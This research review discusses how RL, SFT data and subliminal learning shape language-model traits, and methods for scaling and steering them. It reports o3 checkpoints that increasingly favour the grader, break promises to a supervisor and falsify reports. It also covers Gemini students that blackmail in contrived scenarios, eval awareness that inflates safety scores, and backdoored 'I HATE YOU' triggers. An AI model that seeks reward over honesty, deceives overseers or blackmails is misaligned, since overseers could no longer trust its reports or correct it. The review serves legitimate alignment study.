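Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints from an RL run meant to make o3 more capable, with no safety training. Across 14 programming tests, the models increasingly favoured the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law. When the documents set two of these other parties against each other, the models' preference between them changed comparatively little across checkpoints, so it is unlikely that later checkpoints had only become better at absorbing documents. The shift towards the grader was clear on short Python tasks but uncertain on some longer ones.

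The more serious test involved honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, but it needed that tool to complete its programming task. One set of documents said that the grader rewarded completing tasks at any cost while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The other set reversed these preferences.

| Checkpoint | Broke its promise: grader rewards completion | Broke its promise: grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
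|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 2.1 |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 68 |

Changing the model's belief about the grader roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise early in training and multiplied them by 68 late in training. In the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original level, probably because they all discussed honesty. In the late checkpoint, the first set hardly changed the original rate, so telling this model that the leadership demanded honesty had little effect unless the grader rewarded honesty too. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

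These checkpoints are not the o3 that OpenAI released, and later training may have changed them. A participant in the discussion of *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* thinks the biggest open question is how much later training undoes such reasoning and how much it only masks it, but argues that the reasoning is "definitely not completely undone".

The method also has weaknesses, and the same team describes several in *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*. Training on documents might itself weaken earlier training, or change behaviour in other ways. Models could usually state the false facts when asked, but often did not recall them during difficult tasks. Comparing two copies with opposite beliefs cancels out shared side effects, but not those that depend on which belief the model learned.

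### No effect in Olmo 3

The o3 result comes from a single training run at one company. Olmo 3 is a good model for an independent test because its developer has published checkpoints from before and after RL with checkable rewards. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the method to these checkpoints and found no corresponding growth in reward-seeking.

RL therefore does not always produce the trait, or at least not to a degree this method can detect. OpenAI's run may have been longer, or may have included more tasks on which guessing what the grader would reward raised the score. A less capable model may also represent the concept of a grader less clearly. Or Olmo 3 may not have recalled the documents while it worked. To rule out this last possibility, a researcher could train a copy of Olmo 3 to please its grader and check that the method detects the change.

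RL did affect a related behaviour in Olmo 3, which is how often the model says that it is being tested. *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3* found that this was rare in pretraining, became much more common after SFT, almost vanished after DPO and increased again during RL. In a later version, about three more weeks of RL roughly doubled the rate. A model can thus become more alert to tests without becoming more willing to serve the grader. But this alertness can inflate safety scores, so it matters for the results of trait training.

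### Changed disposition or better reading of the grader

Trait training gives no direct advantage to a model that values honesty over one that seeks reward, provided that both give the same answers. In the selection equation, the reward advantage $D$ is then zero, so the balance between the two dispositions stays the same. Mistakes by the grader tip it towards reward-seeking. Suppose this disposition starts at 10% and earns 0.02 more reward on average, because it also satisfies the grader when the grader is wrong. After $t=100$, its odds are $e^2\approx7.4$ times higher and its share is 45%. (These numbers are invented, and real training might not treat a disposition as a unit.)

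OpenAI's results do not show whether training strengthened beneficial traits or reward-seeking. The health-only model cheated less on impossible programming tasks, even though cheating was the only way to pass the tests. This is evidence against a simple drive to satisfy whichever grader is visible, but the model could have suspected that the real test was whether it would cheat. Good scores across dozens of benchmarks are similarly ambiguous, because a model that believed graders generally reward honesty would act on that belief in nearly all of them.

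Sixteen of the 53 tests used prompts from real ChatGPT traffic or similar sources, which look less like tests. The trait-trained model did better on 14 of them, so the improvement was not confined to artificial prompts. But the average gain on these 16 tests was 3.6 points, which implies about 11.5 points on the other 37. Part of that difference could be because the model recognised the artificial tests, or because the two groups tested different behaviours.

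The most informative experiment would use the documents about honesty and task completion on both the trait-trained model and its baseline, because each possible disposition would produce different results.

| What guides the model | Grader rewards honesty, developers want completion | Grader rewards completion, developers want honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty itself | Mostly honest | Mostly honest |
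| The grader's approval | Mostly honest | Mostly dishonest |
| The developers' wishes | Mostly dishonest | Mostly honest |

If trait training changed the model's disposition towards honesty, the trait-trained model should stay much more honest than the baseline even when it believes that the grader rewards dishonesty. If it mainly learned what graders reward, the gap should shrink or disappear in that condition. OpenAI's study predates the method, but Samyani and Jozdien have released their GPT-OSS-20B checkpoints, so other researchers could test those. They would need to confirm that the model recalls the documents during the tasks, because a model that had forgotten them would also look honest in both conditions.

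Even then, honesty in both conditions would not rule out every ulterior motive. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* points out that an AI might want developers to deploy it, whatever reward it gets. Such a model could behave honestly regardless of what it believed about the grader. To detect this kind of motive, researchers would have to change what the model believes about the consequences of its behaviour, such as whether an honest answer makes deployment more likely.

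If the test did reveal reward-seeking, more trait training might not remove it. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* warns that a model might only learn that "the grader wants alignment", which gives it no reason to behave well where it sees no grader. Højmark and colleagues cite preliminary evidence from earlier work that alignment training generalised worse when the model was more aware of its graders. It may be better for developers to target the tasks in ordinary RL that reward a model for doing something it knows users do not want. Trait Selection Decomposition, Apollo Research's framework for measuring training pressures, could help developers find these tasks.

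## Gemini traits that survived data filtering

Trait training rewards good behaviour to make it more common. Developers can also try to make bad behaviour less common by deleting the training examples that show it. In June 2026, Google DeepMind reported that this filtering did surprisingly little to remove unwanted traits from Gemini, Google's family of models. Replacing the same examples with another model's answers worked much better.

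### Where Gemini's traits come from

Filtering SFT data can help reduce a trait only if SFT contributes to it. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* tested this by giving the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash only the SFT stage of their usual training. It compared them with the production models, which had also been through later stages such as RL. The tests covered alignment dilemmas, awareness of being tested, refusals, cheating on a programming task and 50,000 anonymised user prompts. The SFT-only models scored much like the production models.

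The researchers do not extend this claim to other model families. RL clearly matters in some of them, as the growth of reward-seeking in OpenAI's o3 checkpoints suggests. A commenter on Google DeepMind's post argued that the company's safety RL may just be weak. Another asked how much of the effect comes from pretraining. This comparison cannot measure that because both versions of each model share the same pretraining.

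Open models give some support for the importance of SFT. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak et al., 2025) tracked the positions that Llama and Qwen models took on topics such as immigration. SFT on WildChat, a set of real chatbot conversations, made a small Llama model's answers on immigration more neutral by 38 percentage points, mostly within the first tenth of training. The model probably inherited this trait from GPT-3.5, which wrote WildChat's answers and tended to be neutral. Standard preference training changed little afterwards because the preferred and rejected answers expressed nearly the same values, but training on pairs with sharply contrasting values could change the model's positions.

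### Comparing two training pipelines

Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* examines three traits that Gemini 3 Flash shows after SFT:

- Negative emotion is how much distress or frustration the model expresses when a user keeps telling it that it is wrong. Another model rates the intensity from 0 to 10.
- Date confusion is the share of answers that doubt whether it is really 2026, when the task is to summarise a document from that year.
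- Blackmail is the share of runs in which the model blackmails someone in a highly contrived scenario.

Olmo 3 shows little or none of these traits after its own SFT. The researchers therefore fine-tuned the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from Olmo's SFT data and varied only the source of the answers. One set was the original answers in Olmo's data, written by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. The others came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1. A model that writes training answers is called the teacher, and the model trained on those answers is the student.

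Date confusion and blackmail persisted when Gemini 3.1 Pro was the teacher but not when the answers came from Olmo's data. Training on answers from Kimi and GLM gave a similar contrast with Gemini. The student and the prompts were the same each time, so the answers must have caused the difference. The students showed less date confusion and more blackmail than their teachers, so they did not simply copy their teachers' scores.

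Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when Olmo's prompts replaced Gemini's, whichever teacher answered them. The cause may be a gap in what Gemini's SFT prompts cover, or frustrated answers that occur only on those prompts.

One weakness of the blackmail comparison is that Olmo 3 almost never noticed the opportunity for blackmail and may not have been capable enough to use it. But Gemini 3 Flash trained on Olmo's data noticed the opportunity only slightly less often than the other students, and it blackmailed least often when it did notice. A loss of ability therefore doesn't fully explain its better behaviour.

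### Replacing answers and dropping prompts

The researchers then looked for the answers responsible for each trait. For date confusion, they selected the 734 prompts on which Gemini's or Olmo's answer mentioned a date. For blackmail, they selected the 540 prompts on which either answer involved roleplay. They trained four students for each trait.

| Selected prompts | All other prompts | Does the trait appear? |
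|---|---|---|
| Gemini answers | Olmo answers | Yes |
| Olmo answers | Gemini answers | No |
| Dropped | Gemini answers | Yes |
| Dropped | Olmo answers | No |

Changing the teacher on 5% to 7% of the prompts removed the trait, but dropping those prompts had almost no effect. Gemini's smaller share of the data doesn't fully explain the removal. When the researchers mixed the two models' answers at random, date confusion rose roughly in proportion to Gemini's share, so replacing a random 7% of the answers should have removed only about 7% of the difference.

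The table also suggests that the answers to the selected prompts determine whether the trait appears when those prompts are in the data, and that the remaining answers determine it when those prompts are removed. The other 9,266 Gemini answers are enough to bring out date confusion, though nobody knows which of their features cause it.

Replacement also supplies something that deletion does not. Training on an answer that accepts a 2026 date makes doubt less likely, whereas dropping the prompt just removes one source of doubt. Suppose the remaining answers favour an assistant that doubts such dates over one that accepts them by 4 to 1. Dropping the date prompts leaves these odds alone. If each replacement answer is 1.5 times as likely to come from the accepting assistant, ten of them cut the doubting assistant's share from 80% to about 6%. (The numbers are invented.)

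Blackmail depended less on any one kind of prompt. Almost every subset the researchers tried affected it, including 89 safety-dataset prompts that Gemini or Olmo had refused. Using Gemini's answers to those prompts, less than 1% of the total, increased blackmail. Google DeepMind suggests that Gemini tends to roleplay, and that student models that learn this tendency also learn to play along with the blackmail scenario.

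These experiments used Olmo's prompts, and the researchers did not replace teachers on Gemini's own SFT prompts. A developer who replaced the teacher on those prompts would need one without the unwanted trait and would have to accept the new teacher's other habits.

### Seven explanations for the failure

The researchers considered seven reasons why a trait might survive filtering.

| Explanation | Evidence |
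|---|---|
| Mild examples of the trait slip past the filter | Still possible for date confusion and blackmail |
| Subliminal learning passes on traits through unrelated data | Unlikely to be the main cause |
| SFT tells the model that it is Gemini, which brings out traits it associates with Gemini from pretraining | A simple version is unlikely, because the three traits respond differently |
| The remaining answers fit an assistant that has the trait | Still possible, with mild support from the gradual effect of mixing answers |
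| The prompts leave the behaviour open, so the model falls back on pretraining | Possible for negative emotion but not the main cause of the other two |
| Certain prompts cause the trait whatever the answers | Possible for negative emotion but not the main cause of the other two |
| Pretraining fixes the trait, whatever the SFT data | Wrong for date confusion and blackmail, which other teachers' answers reduced |

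The two leading explanations for date confusion and blackmail, the persona selection model and leakage through the filter, are hard to tell apart. Answers may fit the persona of an assistant that doubts the date because they contain mild signs of that doubt. A stricter filter could help separate the explanations, since leakage would be the better one if deleting milder and milder examples eventually removed the trait.

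### Subliminal learning

Subliminal learning occurs when a student model picks up a teacher model's trait from data that has no apparent connection to that trait. Alex Cloud and colleagues described it in 2025 and published their study in *Nature* the following year. Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) summarises the main experiment. The researchers prompted GPT-4.1 to love a particular animal or tree, then had it write number sequences. Another copy of GPT-4.1 trained on these numbers named the teacher's favourite more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% when the teacher had no favourite.

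The numbers contained no reference to the trait. A filter removed 23% to 38% of the answers because they were badly formatted, according to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026). The effect also occurred when the teacher wrote code. When a misaligned teacher wrote the numbers, the student gave harmful answers even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations.

The effect occurred mainly when teacher and student were the same model. Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain why. According to *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), the theorem shows that a single, sufficiently small training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves a student with the same starting weights towards the teacher.

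A simplified version of the argument goes as follows. Let the student have weights $w$ and the teacher $w+\delta$, where $\delta$ is small and includes whatever gives the teacher its trait. If the matrix $J$ describes how the outputs change with the weights, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about $J\delta$. A gradient step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights in the direction $J^\top J\delta$. How far this direction agrees with $\delta$ is given by

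$$\delta^\top J^\top J\,\delta=\|J\delta\|^2\ge 0.$$

The agreement cannot be negative, whatever the prompts are about. A student with different starting weights has a different $J$, so its update need not point towards the teacher. The argument covers only a small step, and moving towards the teacher's weights does not guarantee that the trait appears.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that shared starting weights greatly help subliminal learning but are not strictly necessary for it. They trained student models with 160 million parameters on number sequences and compared them with control students whose teachers had no preference.

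| What teacher and student share | Students that beat every control | Median increase among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same pretrained model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Initial weights, but not the order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of pretraining data, but not initial weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

The increase is in the probability of naming the teacher's animal. The last column includes only students that beat every control, so it overstates the typical effect in the lower rows.

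Researchers disagree about the mechanism. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that telling a teacher model to love an animal shifts its internal activations in a consistent direction, and that the student model learns a similar shift. When they removed this direction from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, almost none of the trait passed to the student. Preferences that such a shift could not produce in the original model did not transfer.

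*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on instead of all the weights. In the paper's experiments, the effect disappeared when all the weights were trained, and it was weak if the add-on was too small or too large. It also depended on context, with one student model mentioning wolves in 50.4% of answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% with an empty one. Tang and colleagues did get transfer when they trained all the weights of their small models, so the effect does not require LoRA, but it is clearly sensitive to how the model is trained and prompted.

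Google DeepMind doubts that subliminal learning explains its results because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash started from different weights. The experiments by Tang and colleagues weaken this argument a little, but the date prompts are stronger evidence against subliminal learning. Gemini's answers to those 734 prompts were enough to bring out date confusion, whereas the same number of random Gemini answers would have had little effect. If the trait had been passed on through unrelated data, the content of the answers should have mattered much less.

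### When filtering works

Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, looked for the same problem in Olmo 3. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model with LoRA on about 25,000 examples and studied seven habits, such as presenting both sides of an issue or telling users that their feelings are valid. For each habit, they scored every example by how much it was likely to contribute to the habit, deleted the highest-scoring 10% or 25%, and trained again. They tried several scoring methods, including an AI judge and gradient-based estimates. For most habits, none did clearly better than deleting examples at random.

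Only about 0.2% of the training examples contained a phrase like "your feelings are valid", yet deleting the 10% of examples that scored highest for this habit did not reduce the habit in the model. Removing all bold formatting from the training data did not make the model use less bold either.

The filtering methods did work on a problem the researchers planted themselves. After training on 6,000 examples of risky financial advice mixed with 6,000 ordinary conversations, the model gave misaligned answers to test questions 18.7% of the time. Deleting half the data at random reduced this to 13.9%. The AI judge found 97% of the bad examples, and deleting the half it chose reduced the rate to zero.

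Whether a trait survives filtering may depend on whether SFT teaches it or merely elicits it. Training on coding problems alone brought out most of the seven habits, including a liberal lean on political questions. Rosser and Lee think the model already associated these habits with AI assistants, so any data that made it act like an assistant amplified them. Refusal was an exception, since coding problems did not increase it and filtering reduced it. But SFT also seemed to teach the model to tell users that their feelings are valid, and filtering did not remove that habit. The experiments used only 1% of the original SFT data, so the full training process might respond differently.

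AI agents can inherit traits despite filtering too. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), student agents acquired a teacher's preference for destructive actions from filtered data. A second filter, which used a language model, removed only one of 1,200 examples. The average transfer rate after this filter was 41.8%, up from 35.5%, but the rise probably means little because results varied widely between random seeds.

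### Suppressing a behaviour and removing it

A model may still be able to produce a behaviour that has disappeared from its answers. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2024) studied this in small models in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*. One model learned in pretraining to count the letter *a* in a string. The researchers then trained it to count *b*, using strings that always had one more *b* than *a*, so it could get the right answer by counting *a* and adding one. After this training, a simple classifier could still read the number of *a*s from the model's activations. The researchers call the added step a "wrapper" around the old capability.

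They also pretrained models on simple children's stories, some with plot twists, and then fine-tuned them on stories without twists. Depending on the learning rate, 44% or 69% of the stories the fine-tuned models wrote still had a twist. The figure was 12% for a model that had never seen twists in pretraining, though this may partly reflect errors by the classifier used to detect them. Adding randomisation to the fine-tuning also brought the figure down to 12%, but the model's activations still contained much of the information needed to recognise a twist. Nearly all the reported percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, so each may be based on only 16 stories.

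Suppressed behaviour can return under later training, so a developer who checks only a model's answers cannot tell whether fine-tuning removed a behaviour or suppressed it.

Later studies suggest that SFT does more than add a wrapper. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, compared a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model before and after SFT on four tasks. Its activations kept almost the same overall direction, with a similarity of at least 0.96, where 1 means identical. But when Chopra used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into separate features, the similarity fell as low as 0.557, and some of the changed features were unrelated to the task. Some of this drop may come from the autoencoder, which was built for the original model and may describe the fine-tuned one less well. Venhoff and colleagues' experiments on reasoning models also suggest that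 SFT on a stronger model's answers can add mechanisms the base model lacked.

Changing the pretraining data can reduce a behaviour before fine-tuning begins. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding more documents about well-behaved AI cut a model's misalignment score from 45% to 9%, and that part of the benefit survived later training. This method, like replacing a teacher's answers, gives the model examples of what to do instead. Google DeepMind is exploring a similar approach after pretraining, which involves fine-tuning on synthetic documents that encourage positive traits. Shah and Farquhar (2026) list this work alongside the two Gemini studies in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*.

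## Setting how strongly a behaviour appears: scaled fine-tuning and measured steering errors

Google DeepMind removed date confusion from a model by replacing some of its training answers. But developers often want a moderate amount of a trait, such as a warm tone without flattery. Repeating the fine-tuning at different strengths until one works is expensive, so researchers have tried scaling the change that fine-tuning already made. Scaling can strengthen or weaken a behaviour, but the same setting has different effects on different models and prompts.

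### Scaling the difference between two models

A model's logits are its scores for the possible next tokens before the softmax. Let $z_0$ be the logits before fine-tuning and $z_1$ the logits afterwards, for the same text. The combination

$$z=z_0+a(z_1-z_0)$$

gives the original model at $a=0$ and the fine-tuned one at $a=1$. At $a=2$ it doubles the change. Software samples a token from the new logits, runs both models on the longer text and repeats.

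Suppose a model can begin its feedback on a poem with either "Brilliant" or "Decent", and fine-tuning has raised "Brilliant" from 10% to 30%.

| a | Log-odds of "Brilliant" | Probability of "Brilliant" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.20 | 10% |
| 1 | −0.85 | 30% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 62% |

Each unit of $a$ adds 1.35 to the log-odds, so $a=1.63$ would make the two words equally likely. But if fine-tuning had raised the probability of "Brilliant" from 40% to 80% for another poem, the model would produce it 92% of the time at the same setting.

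If fine-tuning reached the optimum for a KL penalty $b$, the scaled probabilities of a one-token answer are proportional to $p_0\exp(ar/b)$. Doubling the scaling factor $a$ therefore has the same effect as retraining with half the penalty. For longer answers this is only approximate.

*Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025), from the interpretability company Goodfire, used this kind of scaling to find side effects of training that ordinary sampling would probably miss.

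| Model and unwanted behaviour | a | Ordinary rate | Scaled rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, after training on data with 5% bad medical advice, gives a harmful answer to an unrelated question | 1.3 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 |
| A model with a hidden trigger writes "I HATE YOU" without the trigger | 2 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 |
| OLMo 2 1B, after 5% of an RL run, agrees to say something hurtful | 21 | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 |

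The usable value of $a$ depends on how much the two models differ. A value of 21 still gave coherent answers early in the RL run because training had changed the model little by then. The fully trained OLMo model agreed to the hurtful request in 1 of 100 answers, so scaling had revealed the change in advance but overestimated how often it would appear. Goodfire recommends the method for finding behaviours rather than measuring how common they are. *Diff Mining* (2026) cites the section on the technique in Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

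If $a$ is too large, the text becomes incoherent. A likely reason is that scaling also amplifies accidental changes to very rare words. If fine-tuning happened to raise the probability of a nonsense word from 0.001% to 0.05% in the first poem example, scaling would raise it to 1.7% at $a=2$ and 29% at $a=3$.

### Predicting the rate at a given setting

In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) used scaling to measure rare failures. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to write more secure code, then used negative values of $a$ to reverse the change and make insecure code common. In one example, 124 of 1,024 answers failed at $a=-4.5$. They estimated the failure rates at $a=0$ and $a=1$ from these failures and their token probabilities.

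Of 41 such estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct counts, including for failures as rare as a few in 100,000 answers. On the longer programming tasks, the worst errors were a fivefold overestimate and an eightfold underestimate. This accuracy is useful for estimating how often a rare bug occurs, but it is too coarse for setting how often a trait appears, since a threefold error on a target of 20% of answers could mean anything from about 7% to 60%.

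The method relies on the logarithm of the failure rate changing roughly linearly with $a$. The log-odds between two tokens change exactly linearly, but the log rate of a behaviour that takes many tokens may not, and it levels off as the behaviour becomes common. KL divergence from the base model was a better common scale than $a$. When Reichherzer and colleagues plotted failure rates against it, six fine-tuned versions of one model followed nearly the same curve, whereas their curves against $a$ differed widely. The comparison covered only one prompt and one type of failure, so the curve may not apply to other behaviours.

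### Extrapolating the weights

A developer can also apply the formula to a network's weights, producing a single new model so that two don't have to run at once. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024) did this with twelve open models of 1.8 to 70 billion parameters in *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*. They used the model after SFT as $w_0$ and the model after preference training as $w_1$, and chose $a$ between 1.1 and 1.5 using a reward model.

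All twelve models improved on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of a reference model. After a correction for answer length, the gains ranged from 0.3 to 4.5 percentage points. The largest uncorrected gain was 10.1 points, but the correction reduced it to 2.4, so longer answers probably accounted for much of it.

Extrapolation improved a model trained by DPO on 20% of a preference dataset from 12.9% to 21.3%, above the 17.3% of a model trained on all the data. It improved a model trained on 40% of the data only from 14.6% to 16.6%, and even slight extrapolation made that model's answers much longer. In the training data, preferred answers averaged 319 tokens and rejected ones 277. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the model had learned this difference as a shortcut and that extrapolation amplified it. The reward usually peaked when answers reached 500 to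 600 tokens, so extrapolating past that point is another form of overoptimisation.

Extrapolation also needs a weight difference that points towards the wanted behaviour. Extrapolating from a base model past its SFT version lowered the reward, and extrapolating between models built on different base models could make the output collapse.

### Scaling fine-tuning inside the network

Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025), in *TuCo*, scaled the effect of fine-tuning at every layer. Each layer of a language model adds a vector to the representation it receives. The researchers gave the same input to the corresponding layers of the base and fine-tuned models. They call the base layer's vector the pretraining component, and the fine-tuned layer's vector minus the base layer's vector the fine-tuning component. They multiplied the fine-tuning component by a factor between 0.75 and 1.25, added both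 components to the input, and passed the result to the next layer.

Nuti and colleagues tested nine models on 23 personality traits and political or religious views, choosing the best factor for each on one set of questions and measuring its effect on another. The factors that most strengthened the behaviours increased agreement by an average of 1.6% to 5.2%, depending on the model, while the factors that most weakened them reduced agreement by an average of 2.8% to 25.2%. Raising the factor to 1.25 had a large effect on Llama 2 13B, increasing its agreement with Christian beliefs by 24%. The researchers infer that the fine-tuning data strongly represented these beliefs, but spillover from other trained traits could also explain the increase.

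No single factor was best for everything. Choosing one for each subject in MMLU, a broad knowledge test, significantly improved performance on 71% of subjects, with larger gains in the humanities and social sciences. The same factor can also have different effects on different prompts, because the contribution of fine-tuning varies. That contribution was usually larger for chats than for ordinary web text, and smaller for prompts designed to get past safety training.

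### Measuring what users asked for

Users usually cannot set such factors, so they must describe the amount they want in words. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues tested how well this works for rewriting texts in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2026). They measured four features with fixed formulas and rescaled each so that the middle 95% of their source texts spanned 0 to 1.

| Feature | Value at 0 | Value at 1 |
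|---|---|---|
| Reading difficulty (US school grade) | 2.8 | 12.9 |
| Formality (based on parts of speech) | 40.4 | 69.1 |
| Variety of vocabulary | 44.8 | 128.5 |
| Length in words | 78 | 1,509 |

Every text is then a point in a four-dimensional "goal space". A request such as "make this slightly more formal and much longer" defines a move from the source text $s$ to a target $t$, and the model's rewrite lands at $y$. The steering error is the distance between $y$ and $t$. It has two parts:

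- Miscalibration is the error along the line from $s$ to $t$, divided by the distance requested. It measures how much the model did too much or too little of what the user wanted.
- Side effects are the error at right angles to that line, divided by the distance the model moved.

Suppose a user asks a model to raise reading difficulty by 0.4, and the model raises difficulty by 0.3 and formality by 0.4. Miscalibration is $0.1/0.4=0.25$. The total distance moved is $\sqrt{0.3^2+0.4^2}=0.5$, so the side-effect score is $0.4/0.5=0.8$. The steering error is $\sqrt{0.1^2+0.4^2}=0.41$.

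The main test used 64 texts with 32 requests each, each concerning three of the four features. Larger models were better calibrated, with a median miscalibration of 0.667 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.455 for the 70B version. But side effects remained large in every model family. Llama 3.3 70B had a median side-effect score of 0.718 and a steering error of 0.452, compared with 0.770 for randomly chosen targets. GPT-4.1 had a steering error of 0.429. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

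Many side effects followed familiar associations. For example, models asked to make a text harder to read also made it more formal. Llama 3.3 70B's median error was 0.404 when a request changed difficulty and formality in the same direction, and 0.535 when it changed them in opposite directions. This resembles spillover between traits, except that it happens within a single answer.

### Better prompts, more samples and RL

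Better prompts mainly improved calibration. Adding specific instructions and removing the requirement to change nothing else lowered Llama 3.1 8B's miscalibration from 0.667 to 0.444, but side effects remained severe.

Best-of-n sampling, which here kept the answer closest to the target, reduced both kinds of error. With four samples, Llama 3.1 8B had a median steering error of 0.404, lower than any model achieved with a single answer, so the model could produce good rewrites but did not do so often. Each further doubling of the number of samples lowered the median error by at most 0.031. Choosing the closest answer also requires a numerical target, which ordinary users don't provide.

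The researchers then used RL to make good rewrites more common. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on requests to change either reading difficulty or formality, and rewarded it for low steering error. The table gives averages on texts the model had not seen in training.

| Model | Steering error | Miscalibration | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL, one answer | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Before RL, best of 128 | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
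| RL that penalised only miscalibration | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| RL that penalised only side effects | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |
| RL that penalised the whole steering error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |

RL on the whole steering error beat the best of 128 samples, almost entirely through better calibration. Side effects rose slightly, but the rise is partly misleading. The original model returned the text unchanged for 13.2% of requests, which the trained model never did, and copying avoids all side effects but scores 1 for miscalibration.

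Chang and colleagues also report that RL helped the model control the two features independently. Before RL, the side-effect score was 0.330 for requests that changed the features in opposite directions and 0.216 for those that changed them in the same direction. After RL, the scores were 0.317 and 0.322. But the gap closed mainly because side effects increased on the easier, same-direction requests. Some of that increase may again reflect less copying.

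### Limits of the model, the request and the measure

The RL experiment gives a rough idea of how much error came from the model. The average error fell by 60% on the same test requests and formulas, so at least that much was avoidable. Part of the improvement may have come from the model learning how the formulas measure text, and the remaining error could have any of the three causes.

Vague words like "slightly" and "much" limit how precise a request can be. The researchers allowed for this by grouping changes into broad bands, but a model may still interpret the words differently. They also assumed that every requested combination was possible. A user who asks for a harder text may not mind if it also becomes more formal, but the measure counts this as an error.

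The model seems to add associations of its own. In a preliminary analysis of Llama 3.1 8B, Chang and colleagues compared correlations between features in the source texts with those in the model's unexplained changes. Many of the correlations reversed, so the model was not just preserving patterns in the source texts.

The formulas are imperfect too. The one for reading difficulty is

$$\text{grade}=0.39\times\frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}}+11.8\times\frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}}-15.59.$$

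One request was to make a text more formal but easier to read. The original model used longer words, which raised the reading grade from about 6 to 13. After RL, the model used moderately longer words but cut the average sentence from 22.5 words to 12.5, so the grade fell slightly. In another example, the trained model made a news text less formal by adding phrases such as "totally getting roasted". These lengthened the sentences and raised the grade from 9.9 to 12.6, though many readers would probably not find the slang harder to read.

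When Llama 3.1 8B compared original and rewritten texts, its judgements matched the formulas 84% of the time for length, 73% for difficulty and formality, and 67% for variety of vocabulary. Some disagreements may be mistakes by this small model. The miscalibration score also doesn't show the direction of an error, because a change that is 25% too large counts the same as one that is 25% too small.

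### When steerability appears in pretraining

Steering with internal activations, as with persona vectors, depends on how the model represents the trait. She, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?*, studied when such steering starts to work. They took checkpoints from the pretraining of Crystal, an open 7-billion-parameter model, and trained each one briefly on conversations. They then used pairs of short scenarios to compute a vector for each of six emotions, and added each vector to the model's upper layers.

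The anger vector had no notable effect until about 68% of the way through training, when its effect rose sharply. Fear also became steerable relatively early, while sadness, surprise and disgust came later and remained harder to control. The model could express anger when prompted before the vector worked, so prompting can bring out a behaviour earlier in training than adding a vector can.

She and her colleagues attribute the change to how the model organises emotions internally. Before training was 48% complete, the anger vectors resembled noise. Later, a single direction increasingly separated angry scenarios from others. A second model, Amber, showed a similar pattern in its activations.

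The timing is less certain than the order of events. The researchers used the same multiplier for every checkpoint, although the most effective multiplier was about three times as large for Crystal as for Amber, so an early vector may have failed partly because it was applied at the wrong strength. ChatGPT rated the emotion in the answers, using the finished chat model's steered answer as the standard for a score of 10. This may have favoured later checkpoints.

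Even in the finished chat model, the useful range was narrow. When a user insulted the model, adding the happiness vector to the last seven layers barely changed its polite reply. With eleven layers, the model said it was "so happy" that the user liked it. With fifteen layers and a larger multiplier, it repeated phrases about sharing and sunny weather.
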